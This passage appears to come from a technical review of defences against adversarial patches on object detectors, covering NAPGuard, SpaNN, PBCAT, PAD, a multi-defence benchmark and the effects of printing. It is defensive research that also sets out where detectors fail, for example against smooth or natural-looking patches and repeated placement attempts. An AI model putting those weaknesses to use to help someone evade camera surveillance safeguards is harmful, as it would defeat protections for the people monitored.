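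The GAP dataset, built for training and testing, has 9,266 images with 25 different patches, 15 of them natural-looking. The training set contains 5,617 of the images.

NAPGuard adds two steps to the plain detector, both based on earlier findings that adversarial patterns mislead networks mainly through high frequencies, meaning detail that changes within a few pixels. A noisy patch has much more of this detail than its surroundings, so a detector can learn to look for that difference. But the fine detail of a natural-looking patch is close to that of the scene, so there is little difference to detect.

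The first step, feature alignment, changes the training so that this difference is less useful. Each image enters the training twice, once as it is and once in a sharpened version:

G(x) = x − ∇²x

∇²x is the Laplacian, the sum of a pixel's four neighbours minus four times the pixel itself. A pixel of 120 with four neighbours of 100 has a Laplacian of −80, so sharpening raises it to 200. Sharpening adds fine detail across the whole image, and a noisy patch no longer stands out as much. The training loss is

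L = (1 − α) L_d + α L_a + β L_p

L_d is the usual detection loss on the original image, and L_a is the same loss on the sharpened one. L_p is the mean squared difference between the network's internal features for the two versions. It pushes the network towards features that stay the same when the surroundings become as detailed as the patch. Wu and colleagues set α to 0.4 and β to 10.

The second step, natural-feature suppression, runs when the detector is in use. NAPGuard removes the high frequencies from a copy of the image, selects the pixels whose remaining value is more than two standard deviations above the mean, and blurs the original image at those pixels. This is meant to soften natural content and leave the adversarial pattern alone. But the formula as printed selects the brightest parts of a blurred image, which seems a crude way to find natural content.

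Nearly all of the improvement comes from the training. Feature alignment alone raised the AP over all patches from 76.8% to 91.9%, while suppression alone raised it to 77.2%. Together they reached 92.2%.

Wu and colleagues divided the test patches into three levels according to how well the plain detector found them, with an AP of 94.8%, 62.9% and 27.1%. According to *SpaNN*, NAPGuard's training data include attacks from the easiest level, so the other two are the better test of unseen patches. NAPGuard reached about 84% and 88% on them. This large improvement suggests that a learned detector can handle new patches much better if the training removes an easy cue. But all the patches were prepared using the same practices and tested on photographs from the same two collections, so a patch in a different setting could be harder to detect.

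### How much accuracy a new patch costs

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, measured the gap between known and new patches directly. They passed each image through a pretrained classification network, either VGG16 or the vision transformer ViT, and trained only a simple classifier on the network's internal features. They tried several classifiers, including AdaBoost, which combines many simple decision rules, and a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the features and was fitted by stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

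They pasted the ten patches of ImageNet-Patch onto photographs from ImageNet and COCO. In each run, they trained on 1,200 clean images and 1,200 images with a single patch, then tested on other photographs, with either the same patch or the nine others. The table gives the linear classifier's accuracy in per cent, with some averages calculated from the published results for the ten patches.

| Features | Photographs | Same patch | Nine other patches |
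|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | COCO | 97.8 | 71.2 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 97.9 | 69.3 |
| ViT | COCO | 96.8 | 79.9 |
| ViT | ImageNet | 96.5 | 76.9 |

AdaBoost with VGG16 features scored even higher on known patches, at 99% or slightly more, but its score was among those that dropped the most on new ones. This is probably because AdaBoost can rely on a few features that identify one particular patch, while a linear classifier spreads its weight over many. Kumar and Agarwal warn that the near-perfect scores on known patches can give "a false sense of security". Choosing a detector by those scores would have led to one of the worst for a future attack.

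The choice of training patch also mattered. With ViT features on COCO, training on one patch gave 73% on the other nine, and training on another gave 86%.

Training on a single patch is a harsh test, since a real defender would use many. But all ten patches came from the same optimisation method, so a "new" patch is only a different pattern of the same kind, which makes the test milder. A natural-looking patch would be a bigger change.

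Kumar and Agarwal also added three kinds of random noise to the test images, including impulse noise, which makes isolated pixels bright or dark. The detectors had not been trained on noisy images. For VGG16 features and known patches, accuracy fell by only 2 to 3 points. For ViT features and new patches, it fell by about 6 points, to 73.7% on COCO and 71.3% on ImageNet. Training with random noise did not help.

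Adding noise to the patched images raised the share that the classifier ResNet-18 assigned to the attacker's target class from 46% to about 78%. Noise alone would lower accuracy, but there is no reason to expect it to shift predictions towards the target class, so it must have made the patch more effective.

### Learning what ordinary images look like

If future patches will differ from the training patches, a defender can train a model only on ordinary images and treat whatever it fits badly as suspicious. NutNet and DIFFender both work on this principle.

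NutNet uses an autoencoder and, like the method of Braunegg and colleagues, treats the parts of an image it reconstructs badly as suspicious. Each piece of the image passes through a narrow layer, and during training the autoencoder learns to use this layer's limited capacity for patterns common in photographs.

This works only if the narrow layer is the right width. If it is too wide, the autoencoder copies everything, including patches, and if it is too narrow, the autoencoder also reconstructs leaves and lettering badly, which causes the same false alarms as the entropy methods.

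DIFFender, which Kumar and Agarwal list among the defences that locate a patch, uses a diffusion model. The defender adds noise to the image and lets the model remove it. Because the model has learned what ordinary content looks like, it restores that content largely intact but reproduces the patch less faithfully, and the differences show where the patch is. The same model can then repaint the region. Since the model is pretrained, the defender has little left to train.

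Both methods should detect a new noise pattern at least as easily as an old one. Natural-looking patches are harder to detect. A picture of a dog is ordinary content, and an autoencoder that works on small pieces of the image cannot tell that the dog is in an odd place. Harmless content that is rare in the training data, such as a painting or the output of an unfamiliar camera, can also be mistaken for a patch. The clean images therefore have to resemble the scenes in which the system will run, as they do for Jedi's threshold.

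### A fixed measurement with a small network behind it

Some detectors compute a measurement by formula and train only a small network to classify the result. This leaves the network with less to learn and less opportunity to memorise particular patches.

Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, use as their measurement whatever a noise filter removes from the image:

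R(x) = x − g(x; σ)

Here g is a wavelet denoiser and σ sets how strongly it smooths. A wavelet transform splits the image into averages and differences at several scales. The denoiser shrinks the differences and rebuilds the image. In the simplest case, two neighbouring pixels of 100 and 104 average 102, and each differs from that by 2. If the denoiser shrinks that difference to 0, both pixels become 102 and the residual is −2 and +2. A patch full of fine detail leaves a dense block of residual, while flat areas leave none.

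A network with three hidden layers then classifies the residual as coming from an attacked or a clean image. Arvinte and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. They deliberately used weak training patches that changed no pixel by more than 8 or 16 of the 255 grey levels. They also included slightly noisy photographs among the clean examples so that the network would not classify noise alone as an attack.

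They then tested the detector on much stronger patches. The table shows, in per cent, how often each attack fooled the classifier and how many clean images the detector wrongly flagged when they set its threshold to catch 95% of attacks.

| Largest change per pixel | Attack success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 15.89 | 25.75 |
| 16 levels | 25.55 | 6.67 |
| 64 levels | 62.77 | 0.03 |
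| No limit | 82.21 | 0.00 |

The most dangerous patches are the easiest to detect, though not for every detector. As with PatchZero, training on subtle patches prepared the detector for obvious ones, at least when it measured features suited to the task. For an older learned detector, trained on the same weak patches but using the classifier's internal features, false alarms rose from 54% to 89% as the attack became stronger.

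The detector also detected unrestricted Carlini-Wagner patches, which were not in its training data, with 98.55% accuracy. For that test, Arvinte and colleagues added a second rule that flags any image for which the classifier's confidence is too low.

These rates are averages over patch positions, but an attacker who can try again needs only one position that works. A detector that independently caught each attempt with 98% probability would catch all of 100 attempts only 13% of the time. When Arvinte and colleagues let the attacker search for a position, their usual setting protected 8% of images at every position. A stricter confidence rule protected about half but flagged 17% of clean images. Smooth patches are also predictably hard to detect from the residual, because they leave little for the denoiser to remove.

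*SpaNN* uses the outputs of the victim model's first layer, which in a convolutional network responds to edges and simple textures. It adds these outputs into a single map and marks every position that reaches a given fraction of the map's maximum. It repeats this for 20 fractions, from 0 to 0.95.

At each fraction, a clustering algorithm joins neighbouring marked positions into groups and discards isolated ones. SpaNN records the number of marked positions, the number of groups, the average distance between points within a group, and how much this distance varies between groups. This gives 80 numbers per image, which describe how the marked area breaks up as the threshold rises. A small network uses them to estimate the probability that the image contains a patch.

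SpaNN uses many thresholds, so nobody has to find the right one, as they did with Jedi. It also doesn't assume that there is only one patch. Its small network needs few training examples. For INRIA, the team trained it on about 120 photographs, a fifth of the training images, with patches made by the method of Thys and colleagues. On a natural-looking patch absent from the training data, SpaNN correctly classified 90% of INRIA images and 86% of Pascal VOC images, counting only attacks that fooled the victim model.

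The team also tried training without any patches, using clean images and, in place of the attacked ones, random numbers. With patches made by Thys and colleagues' method, accuracy on INRIA fell only slightly, from 97.6% to 96.2%. On Pascal VOC, which has more varied scenes, it fell from 95.7% to 84.2%, and for the natural-looking patch it was only 71.7%. So clean images can be enough in a narrow setting, but examples of patches still help a lot when the scenes vary.

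SpaNN raises an alarm without locating the patch. Unlike the alarm built on Jedi, it does not depend on a change in the victim model's prediction, so it can also detect attacks that fail. This would help an operator who wants to know that someone is experimenting with patches. However, SpaNN needs access to the victim model's first layer, and its experiments used a separate small network trained for each dataset.

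### Retraining the victim model instead

All of these methods except Ad-YOLO leave the victim model as it is. With adversarial training, the defender skips the search for patches and teaches the model to work in spite of them. Li, Zhu and colleagues, in *PBCAT*, do this for object detectors. Training becomes a contest between two searches:

min over weights θ of E[ max over perturbations δ of L(θ, x + δ) ]

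For each training image x, the inner search looks for the change δ that raises the detection loss L the most. The outer search then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered image.

PBCAT changes an image in two ways. For half of the objects, it places a patch at a random position within the object's box, divides the patch into 64 squares, and keeps the half where the loss is most sensitive to the pixels. It also perturbs the whole image by at most 4 of 255 grey levels.

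The faint perturbation is meant to help the detector handle attacks it has not seen, especially clothing with an adversarial pattern all over it. Li and colleagues first tried enlarging the training patches, but very large ones hid so much of each object that the training went badly. The perturbation covers the whole object and leaves it recognisable. Against one such clothing pattern, the retrained detector reached an AP of about 60% with the full method, although the training data contained no clothing of this kind. Without the perturbation and the selection of squares, its AP was 1.6%.

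PBCAT trains the whole detector on COCO's 118,287 training images, starting from a network that has already had adversarial training. To limit computation, it uses each gradient calculation to update both the weights and the perturbation. Li and colleagues say the total computation is about the same as for ordinary training.

That is still far more than the 120 photographs SpaNN used on INRIA, and the defender has to repeat the retraining for every protected model. Retraining also requires the model's weights, which rules it out for closed systems. A retrained model raises no alarm, so the operator may never learn that someone is wearing a patch. On the other hand, the defence has no separate patch finder for an attacker to fool, and no mask that could erase part of the scene by mistake.

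## How signal features and learned detectors compare on the same tests

Almost every result so far comes from the people who built the defence being tested. They also chose the patches, the victim model and where on the body the patch went, and they set up the rival methods. Comparing Jedi's figures with SAC's across two such papers is therefore very unreliable. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues runs nine defences on the same tests and two more on a smaller set. The three best score almost the same, though they work differently. NutNet is an autoencoder trained on clean images, PAD measures how poorly a region matches its surroundings, and NAPGuard was trained on examples of patches.

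### How the benchmark works

The team used 13 attack methods to make 94 patches against 11 object detectors: SSD, CenterNet, RetinaNet, Mask R-CNN, Faster R-CNN, the transformer-based DDETR and five versions of YOLO. They ran eight of the methods against all 11 detectors, which produced 88 patches, and the other five methods produced six more. The collection has 1,000 photographs from INRIA and COCO for each patch, or 94,000 images in total.

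In the hiding attacks, every labelled person in a photograph wears the patch. The attacker knows the victim model's weights but does not account for the defence. The optimisation also penalises total variation, which makes the patches smoother and should make a defence based on gradients less effective.

LGS needed the largest change to fit the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues argue that smoothing pixels does little against patches that are already smooth, so they filled in the regions that LGS marks instead of darkening the detail in them. The benchmark therefore tests how LGS finds patches, not the complete defence from 2018. SAC and Jedi ran with the weights and settings from their original papers. The published code for DIFFender was incomplete, so the team reconstructed part of it, which may partly explain DIFFender's poor results.

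### Protection against hiding attacks

The table gives the AP for people, in per cent. "Mean" is the average over the attacks and all 11 victim models. "Lowest" is the AP for the worst combination of attack and victim model. The next column, calculated from the published results, averages each victim model's AP under its worst attack. The last column gives the AP on clean images.

| Defence | What it relies on | Mean | Lowest | Average of the worst cases | Clean images |
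|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.74 | – | – | 92.70 |
| NutNet | autoencoder trained on clean images | 76.53 | 55.79 | 69.3 | 89.41 |
| PAD | mutual information and recompression | 76.12 | 40.99 | 66.1 | 91.41 |
| NAPGuard | training on patches | 75.94 | 46.93 | 64.7 | 92.68 |
| LGS | gradients | 71.58 | 29.55 | 51.2 | 86.64 |
| Ad-YOLO | training on patches | 63.12 | 26.59 | 48.2 | 92.69 |
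| SAC | training on patches | 60.88 | 20.62 | 41.5 | 92.70 |
| Jedi | entropy | 58.85 | 18.96 | 48.4 | 87.86 |
| Zmask | unusual activity inside the victim model | 56.71 | 6.43 | 36.6 | 90.99 |
| DIFFender | diffusion model | 56.23 | 11.98 | 40.8 | 86.55 |

Surprisingly, LGS, a gradient formula from 2018, beats SAC and Ad-YOLO on 10 of the 11 victim models, and beats Jedi and DIFFender on all 11. Training on patches is therefore not enough by itself to make a better detector. SAC learned from noise-like patches, and a network trained on the wrong examples can evidently do worse than an untrained formula.

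But LGS is unreliable. Its average falls by 20 points, from 71.6 to 51.2, when only the worst attack on each victim model counts, while PAD's falls by 10 and NutNet's by 7. An attacker who can try several patches will use the one that works, so these worst-case averages measure security better than the overall mean does. LGS still ranks fourth on them. The lowest single value is a harsher measure because it depends on one combination of attack and victim model. For eight of the nine defences, that combination involves DDETR, whose AP under attack is only 4.56 without a defence.

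The gap of 0.6 points between the top three is too small to rank them. NAPGuard has the highest mean on five victim models, NutNet on four and PAD on two. A different mix of attacks could also easily change which of the top three comes first, because three of the eight attack methods used on every victim model are variants of T-SEA and two more come from a single paper on adversarial textures.

YOLOv7 withstands the patches fairly well without a defence, with an AP of 65.14, and adding NutNet lowers this to 63.66. NutNet also lowers YOLOv7's AP on clean images from 95.58 to 87.20, the largest clean-image drop among the detectors tested. When the victim model is already fairly robust, a defence that removes too much of the scene can do more harm than the attack.

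The means exclude some of the hardest patches. One is AdvCloak, a rectangular patch that the team made only against YOLOv2 and YOLOv3. SAC's AP against it is 4.17, far below SAC's lowest value in the table, 20.62. LGS reaches 30.56 against the same patch, PAD 59.04 and NutNet 64.14.

### False objects and several patches at once

Zheng and colleagues also tested an appearing attack, in which a patch makes YOLOv2 detect a person where there is none. AP here measures detection of these nonexistent people, so lower is better. Without a defence it was 35.43. PAD and NutNet reduced it to 0, NAPGuard to 1.04 and LGS to 3.13, but it remained at 19.26 with Jedi and 18.23 with SAC. Ad-YOLO barely changed it (35.13), because its network also detected the patch as a person.

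This supports the expectation that pixel measurements should depend little on what the patch is for. The test is lenient, though, because the photographs contain no real people, so a defence is not penalised for masking half the background.

The remaining two of the 11 defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, are certified, which means there is a mathematical proof that no patch within stated limits, for example on size and number, can defeat them. Because the proof holds only within those limits, the team compared these two separately, using T-SEA patches against YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. With one patch on YOLOv3, DetectorGuard had an AP of 68.50 and ObjectSeeker 69.16, about the same as Jedi (68.37) and well below LGS (78.37) and NutNet (87.42).

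The comparison slightly understates the value of the certified methods, because they offer a guarantee, which AP doesn't measure. With three patches, LGS fell to 72.63 and NutNet to 82.09. ObjectSeeker goes through possible patch locations one by one, and Zheng and colleagues report that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

### The price on clean images

The three defences trained on patches barely lower AP on clean images. SAC leaves it unchanged to two decimals, and Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard lower it by 0.01 and 0.02 points. LGS lowers it by 6.06 points and Jedi by 4.84. This is the clearest advantage of learned detectors in the benchmark, and it fits the argument that a network trained on thousands of harmless hedges and shop signs learns not to mistake them for patches.

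Averaging AP over patched and clean images, which is only approximately valid, gives a rough estimate of how common patches must be for each method to raise the overall score. LGS gains about 41 points on patched images and loses 6 on clean ones, so it helps only if more than about one image in eight contains a patch. The break-even point is about one in 15 for NutNet, about one in 36 for PAD, and well below one in 1,000 for NAPGuard.

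Few cameras will record patches in as many as one image in eight. An operator may still want LGS, because someone who hides on purpose is probably a bigger problem than a pedestrian missed at random. But if the detector is meant to prevent collisions, it needs to avoid those random misses.

PAD loses only 1.29 points of AP, but it could still be removing a good deal of harmless scenery, because masks over empty background do not lower AP.

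### Speed

A defence based on signal features can be slower than a trained network, although people often choose signal features because they expect formulas to need little computation. In the benchmark, PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, and the images are only 416 by 416 pixels. A camera that records 25 frames per second would produce 750 frames in that time. Running PAD on the whole collection of 94,000 images, one after another, would take about a month. SAC, a trained network, was the fastest of the nine defences, and NutNet was also among the fastest.

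The delay comes more from PAD than from signal features in general. PatchBlock, which also uses mutual information, calculated it in about 60 milliseconds per image on a laptop, and *We Can Always Catch You* describes its check for patch signatures, which includes entropy, as capable of real-time detection. But PAD is the accurate one among the methods built on fixed measurements, and the trained methods that match its accuracy are much faster. PAD is still usable for checking stored images, where half a minute per image may be acceptable.

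### Why finding the patch and protecting the person are different things

NAPGuard located patches more accurately than any other defence in the benchmark. NutNet's accuracy was only average, yet attacks against it had the lowest success rate. The next table shows the same pattern for two attacks: the method of Thys and colleagues, and TC-EGA, which generates a texture meant to work from many viewing angles. "Overlap" is the IoU pooled over all images, and both columns are in per cent.

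| Defence | Thys: overlap | Thys: person AP | TC-EGA: overlap | TC-EGA: person AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.89 | – | 44.41 |
| SAC | 20.92 | 52.37 | 31.84 | 58.75 |
| Ad-YOLO | 17.85 | 57.34 | 35.90 | 64.32 |
| PAD | 21.35 | 68.36 | 21.38 | 72.78 |
| NutNet | 20.80 | 72.32 | 43.79 | 80.16 |
| NAPGuard | 65.18 | 74.36 | 49.23 | 68.20 |

Against the patch of Thys and colleagues, SAC, PAD and NutNet have nearly the same overlap, but their APs differ by up to 20 points. Against TC-EGA, PAD protects better than NAPGuard, even though its overlap is less than half of NAPGuard's.

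Part of the explanation is that two very different mistakes can have the same IoU. Suppose a patch measures 40 by 40 pixels, or 1,600 in total. A mask of 18 by 18 pixels inside it has an IoU of 324 / 1,600, or 0.20. A mask of 90 by 90 pixels that contains the whole patch has an IoU of 1,600 / 8,100, which is also 0.20. The small mask leaves four fifths of the patch in place, so the patch may still work. The large mask removes the whole patch along with 6,500 other pixels, but losing those does little harm if they show only a wall. Zheng and colleagues found that SAC's masks tend to be small and to lie within the patch, while PAD's often include large areas of background.

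In the benchmark, the defences were also better at locating large patches than small ones, but worse at restoring the AP. A large patch is easier to find, which raises the overlap, but it covers more of the person, so less is left to detect after removal.

The score also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose a defence outlines a 10,000-pixel patch perfectly in one photograph and completely misses a 400-pixel patch in another. Pooling the pixels gives 10,000 / 10,400, or 0.96, while averaging the scores of the two images gives 0.50. The benchmark reports both versions. A pooled score much higher than the per-image average suggests that a defence does well mainly on large patches, and SAC, Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard and NutNet all tend to show this pattern.

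The AP of the protected object is the relevant measure for an operator who only wants the victim model to keep working. Locating the patch matters more to someone who needs to know which sign or jacket carries it, and NAPGuard is the best of the nine at that.

### What more training data can do

SAC and Ad-YOLO may have done poorly because learning from patches is a poor approach, or only because they had learned from too few kinds of patch. To find out, Zheng and colleagues retrained both, along with NAPGuard, on their own collection. They kept AdvCloak and the shirt pattern AdvTshirt out of the training data. The table gives the person AP before and after retraining.

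| Patch type | In the training data | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | yes | 51.82 → 71.61 | 66.61 → 72.47 | 83.61 → 86.31 |
| TC-EGA | yes | 58.16 → 71.36 | 63.49 → 70.91 | 68.51 → 85.30 |
| Thys and colleagues' method | yes | 56.53 → 73.29 | 65.54 → 72.07 | 78.45 → 85.10 |
| AdvCloak | no | 4.17 → 71.29 | 18.29 → 22.36 | 52.21 → 73.16 |
| AdvTshirt | no | 34.27 → 64.47 | 8.19 → 37.53 | 50.21 → 70.89 |

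The reported average improvement of 15.09 points includes two natural-looking patch types. The average is 9.6 points for the types in the training data and 28.7 for the two that were not. A detector that merely memorised its training data would be expected to show the opposite pattern, but the unseen types also had far more room for improvement, and SAC's 67-point gain on AdvCloak accounts for a fifth of the total.

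The gains on familiar types probably overstate how much retraining would help against a new attacker. The team split the collection into 56,400 images for training and 37,600 for testing. At 1,000 images per patch, the training set holds 56.4 patches' worth of images, so at least some patches must appear in both sets, on different photographs. AdvCloak and AdvTshirt are better evidence, but they include only three patches in total.

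Even so, the change on AdvCloak is large. Before retraining, SAC scored far below every signal-based method on this patch (LGS 30.56, Jedi 35.24, PAD 59.04). Afterwards, SAC and NAPGuard scored higher than all of them and higher than NutNet. Better data does not fix every design, since Ad-YOLO gained only 4 points and stayed near the bottom.

Detection accuracy depends heavily on the training data. When Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on APRICOT instead, its AP fell from 52.21 to 43.85 on AdvCloak and from 50.21 to 41.27 on AdvTshirt. APRICOT's patches are printed, photographed and designed to create false objects, so they may be unsuitable for training a detector that has to find digital patches on people. SAC retrained on GAP, the smaller collection used for NAPGuard, reached 63.19 on AdvCloak, only about 8 points below the 71.29 it reached with the larger one.

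A defender who uses fixed formulas cannot improve in this way. If new patches show that a threshold is wrong, someone can adjust it, but a method with four or five settings gains little from 56,400 labelled images.

### High-resolution street scenes

Signal-feature methods and learned detectors can both fail when the type of image changes. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tests PAD and NAPGuard on INRIA and on high-resolution driving images, where the people are small compared with the frame. Both defences worked well on INRIA, but on the driving images NAPGuard's AP for locating patches fell by about half. PAD often missed the patch or marked only a small part of it, and sometimes mistook buildings behind the pedestrians for patches. The attack's success rate after applying PAD was about the same as before, or higher.

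The paper attributes the good results on INRIA to training on that set. This makes sense for NAPGuard but not for PAD, which does not learn from patches. PAD's clean-up steps may be a better explanation, because they delete regions narrower than a threshold that grows with the image, from 18 pixels in a photograph 480 pixels high to about 40 in one 1,080 pixels high.

### Where the ELA and texture detectors stand

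The benchmark includes neither detector from Bunzel, Frick and colleagues (2024), and no published study seems to compare them with a learned detector on the same tests. The group's later chapter compares statistical detectors with each other across several kinds of attack, but not with learned detectors.

The closest comparison comes from two separate papers that both use ImageNet and ImageNet-Patch. ELA reached an accuracy of 93% (on the likely reading of the published range) and the texture features 86%. Kumar and Agarwal's linear classifiers scored between 96% and 98% on ImageNet photographs with the patch they had been trained on, but only 69% to 77% with the nine others. Taken at face value, these results show that a simple learned detector is more accurate than the signal features on the patch it was trained on, but clearly less accurate on other patches.

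The two papers used different subsets, perhaps with different proportions of patched images, and each learned classifier was trained on just one patch. A classifier trained on thirty patches might well close the gap, as the retraining of SAC suggests. These figures also cannot be compared with the benchmark's, because whole-image accuracy does not convert into person AP.

Of the methods in the benchmark, LGS and PAD are the most similar to the Fraunhofer detectors, because LGS resembles the contrast feature and PAD uses recompression. The LGS results suggest that texture features may do respectably on average but badly against a well-chosen patch, though nobody has checked this.

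The benchmark's images would put ELA at a disadvantage. The team padded or resized every photograph to 416 by 416 pixels and saved it as a lossless PNG. Resizing removes most of the traces of earlier JPEG compression that ELA can use. PAD's recompression map must have had the same disadvantage, yet PAD still came second. A fair test of ELA would involve pasting the patches into the original JPEG files and running the learned detectors on the same images.

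### False alarms in ordinary use

The benchmark counts detected people, so it doesn't measure the false alarm rate. Papers that report accuracy for whole images often use test sets in which patches are far more common than they would be in practice. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) is typical. Its patch detector, a small standard network (ResNet-18) trained on 500 patched and 500 clean COCO images, correctly classified 90% of the images in a test set that was also half patched and half clean.

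The following table extends the earlier example of one patched image in 1,000 to more accurate detectors. The figures are illustrative, not test results, and again assume that a detector's sensitivity (the share of patched images it recognises) equals its specificity (the share of clean images it recognises).

| Sensitivity and specificity | True alarms per 1,000 images | False alarms per 1,000 images | Share of alarms that are right |
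|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 | 199.8 | 1 in 251 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 99.9 | 1 in 112 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 9.99 | 1 in 11 |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1 in 2 |

The first row corresponds roughly to the Fraunhofer detectors on photographed patches and the second to the ResNet-18 detector. Moving from 80% to 90% halves the false alarms but still leaves many. A camera that checks one image per second checks 86,400 a day, which would produce about 17,000 false alarms at 80% and more than 8,600 at 90%.

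Waiting until several images in a row trigger the detector would reduce false alarms only if its mistakes were independent. With a fixed camera they are not, because a hedge that triggers the detector in one image is still there in the next. An operator could mask out such a hedge by hand, but new ones keep coming into view when the camera is on a moving car.

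## Whether the signal survives printing and photography

All 94,000 images in the benchmark's main collection contain patches pasted in by software. To attack a camera in the street, someone has to print the patch, which the camera then photographs. The printer narrows the patch's range of colours, the lens blurs it, the sensor adds noise, and the camera saves patch and scene together as one JPEG. These steps weaken some signal features much more than others.

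### Printing, light and distance

A printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen, and black ink on matte paper still reflects some light. If a patch uses all grey levels from 0 to 255 equally often, but its levels in the photograph only run from 40 to 200, its gradients shrink by more than a third, while its entropy drops by only about 0.7 bits.

Dim light compresses the range further. LGS rescales gradients relative to the steepest edge in the image, so a uniform change in light cancels out, but a shaded patch still has weak gradients if the steepest edge is in the sun. Texture features can fail completely. With 8 grey levels, a dark patch whose pixels all lie between 0 and 31 falls into a single level and has the same contrast and energy as a blank wall. Mutual information depends only on which values occur together, so darkening a window doesn't change it as long as distinct grey levels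 stay distinct.

Sensor noise raises the entropy of flat areas much more than that of detailed ones. Noise with a standard deviation of 8 grey levels gives a blank wall an entropy of about 5 bits, but adds almost nothing to a patch that already has 7 bits. So the gap between patch and wall narrows in low light, where sensors are noisier.

Distance and resizing have the largest effect on fine detail. The photographs in APRICOT, the collection of printed patches, have about 12 megapixels, and Braunegg and colleagues report that the patch usually covers about 2% of the image. A square patch seen head-on is then about 490 pixels wide, enough to retain most of the detail in a pattern that measured 600 by 600 pixels before printing. But one of the team's detectors first shrinks each photograph to 600 by 600 pixels, which leaves the patch about 85 pixels wide. Each remaining pixel is the average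 of about 50 pixels of the original pattern.

If the pattern were pure noise, this averaging would reduce its gradients to one seventh and its texture contrast, which squares the differences, to one forty-ninth. Its entropy would fall from 8 bits to about 5.4. That is within the range of fixed thresholds that Tarchoun and colleagues tried for Jedi, so the patch would no longer stand out clearly from a busy street scene.

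Pure noise is the worst case, though. An attacker who wants a patch to work at many distances optimises it at many sizes, so the part of the pattern that fools the model has to be made of larger shapes. A block 50 pixels wide in the original pattern still spans 7 pixels in the shrunken photograph and keeps most of its contrast with its neighbours. Braunegg and colleagues describe a trade-off in which textures that survive photography are usually more noticeable to people. They call it an open question whether such patches are also easier for a program to detect.

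### The first detectors tested on APRICOT

The APRICOT team's baseline experiments from 2019 suggest that the signal survives printing and photography, at least for vivid patches. The team tested a Faster R-CNN patch detector, trained on synthetic patches, on APRICOT's 873 test photographs. It trained some versions to detect only patches and others to detect both patches and ordinary objects. As a control, it also trained versions on squares and other shapes filled with random noise instead of an adversarial pattern. The table gives the AP for locating the printed patches, in per cent, at an IoU of 0.5.

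| Training patches | Patches and ordinary objects | Patches only |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, full intensity | 94.3 | 73.9 |
| Adversarial, varied intensity | 93.7 | 61.5 |
| Random noise | 93.6 | 47.8 |

A detector trained without adversarial patches found the printed ones almost as well as a detector trained on real attacks, provided it had also learned what ordinary objects look like. Shape, colour and strength of texture were apparently enough to detect the patches, and these cues survived printing and photography. The confident false alarms were mostly colourful, heavily textured objects, which fixed formulas also misjudge.

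Training on ordinary objects helped a great deal here, whereas Wu and colleagues found that a dedicated patch detector did better on natural-looking patches. The two results may be compatible, because training on kites and umbrellas helps a detector avoid mistaking them for colourful patches, but helps less when the patch resembles an ordinary picture.

The team also tried methods that had not been trained on patches. Their autoencoder rebuilt windows of 32 by 32 pixels, and its reconstruction errors separated patch windows from others well, although foliage again caused false alarms. Comparing the autoencoder's compressed description of each window with those of ordinary windows worked poorly. The method detected patches by the detail lost in compression, so it closely resembles the busyness measures.

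Two further methods inspected the victim model's detections. One compared a detection's internal features with those of normal objects in the same class, and the other was the stability check with random dropout. Both helped identify which 273 of the 4,428 detections were caused by patches, and the stability check alone did almost as well as the two combined.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because APRICOT's patches were not designed to look natural. Like the edge-based detector of Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause, they show that photographing a patch doesn't necessarily erase its busyness.

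### One JPEG save for patch and scene

ELA is more vulnerable to printing and photography, because a photographed patch has the same compression history as its background. The phone rounds the coefficients of both to multiples of the same steps, even if the attacker's pattern was a JPEG before it was printed.

Suppose the phone uses a step of 10 for every coefficient. If the defender resaves the photograph with the same step, almost nothing changes and the error map is black, even over the patch. So the setting that works best for a pasted patch is useless for a photographed one. If the defender uses a step of 6 instead, a coefficient of 10 becomes 12, one of 20 becomes 18, and one of 30 stays at 30. If these three values are equally common, their average error is 1.33. Coefficients of zero stay at zero.

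A patch block and a hedge block with 30 non-zero coefficients each would then both have a total error of 40, while a block of plain wall with 3 would have an error of 4. ELA would then roughly measure how much fine detail a block contains, so it would have trouble telling patches from foliage, as gradient-based detection does.

If this argument is right, ELA should lose its advantage over texture features on photographed patches. The results in *Signals Are All You Need* are consistent with this, since ELA was well ahead on both digital test sets but one point behind on APRICOT and COCO. This is only weak support, because compression alone could partly separate the two photo collections.

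PAD provides more direct evidence. It uses one map based on recompression and another based on mutual information. Jing and colleagues tested each map alone against five pasted patches, with YOLOv8n as the victim model. Recompression did better on four of the five and averaged 84.0% mAP, compared with 78.6% for mutual information. Using both maps raised the average only to 84.4%, so the mutual information map added very little on pasted patches.

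For printed patches, they report the reverse. The same camera captures the patch and the scene, which weakens the difference in image quality and makes mutual information the more useful map. This follows from the argument about ELA, but they give no separate figures for the two maps on photographs. They also suggest that PAD would improve if its weights were adjusted for each kind of attack, but an operator would then need to know which kind to expect.

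The advantage of mutual information could also simply reflect entropy, which estimates of mutual information can partly follow. PAD's mutual information map may therefore survive photography because the patch still looks busy in a photograph. Some differences in image quality between the patch and the scene may also remain. Braunegg and colleagues printed 20 of their patches 10 inches wide from patterns of 256 by 256 pixels, so each pixel is a square about 1 millimetre wide. A close-up could show these squares, which would appear nowhere else in the scene.

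### PAD's own tests on printed patches

Jing and colleagues ran PAD with unchanged settings on APRICOT's development set, which has 138 photographs of six patches. An attack counted as successful if Faster R-CNN predicted the patch's target object with a confidence of at least 0.30 in a box whose IoU with the patch was at least 0.10. The attack success rate was 2.27% with PAD and 0.1 points lower with SAC, which was trained on APRICOT patches with accurate outlines.

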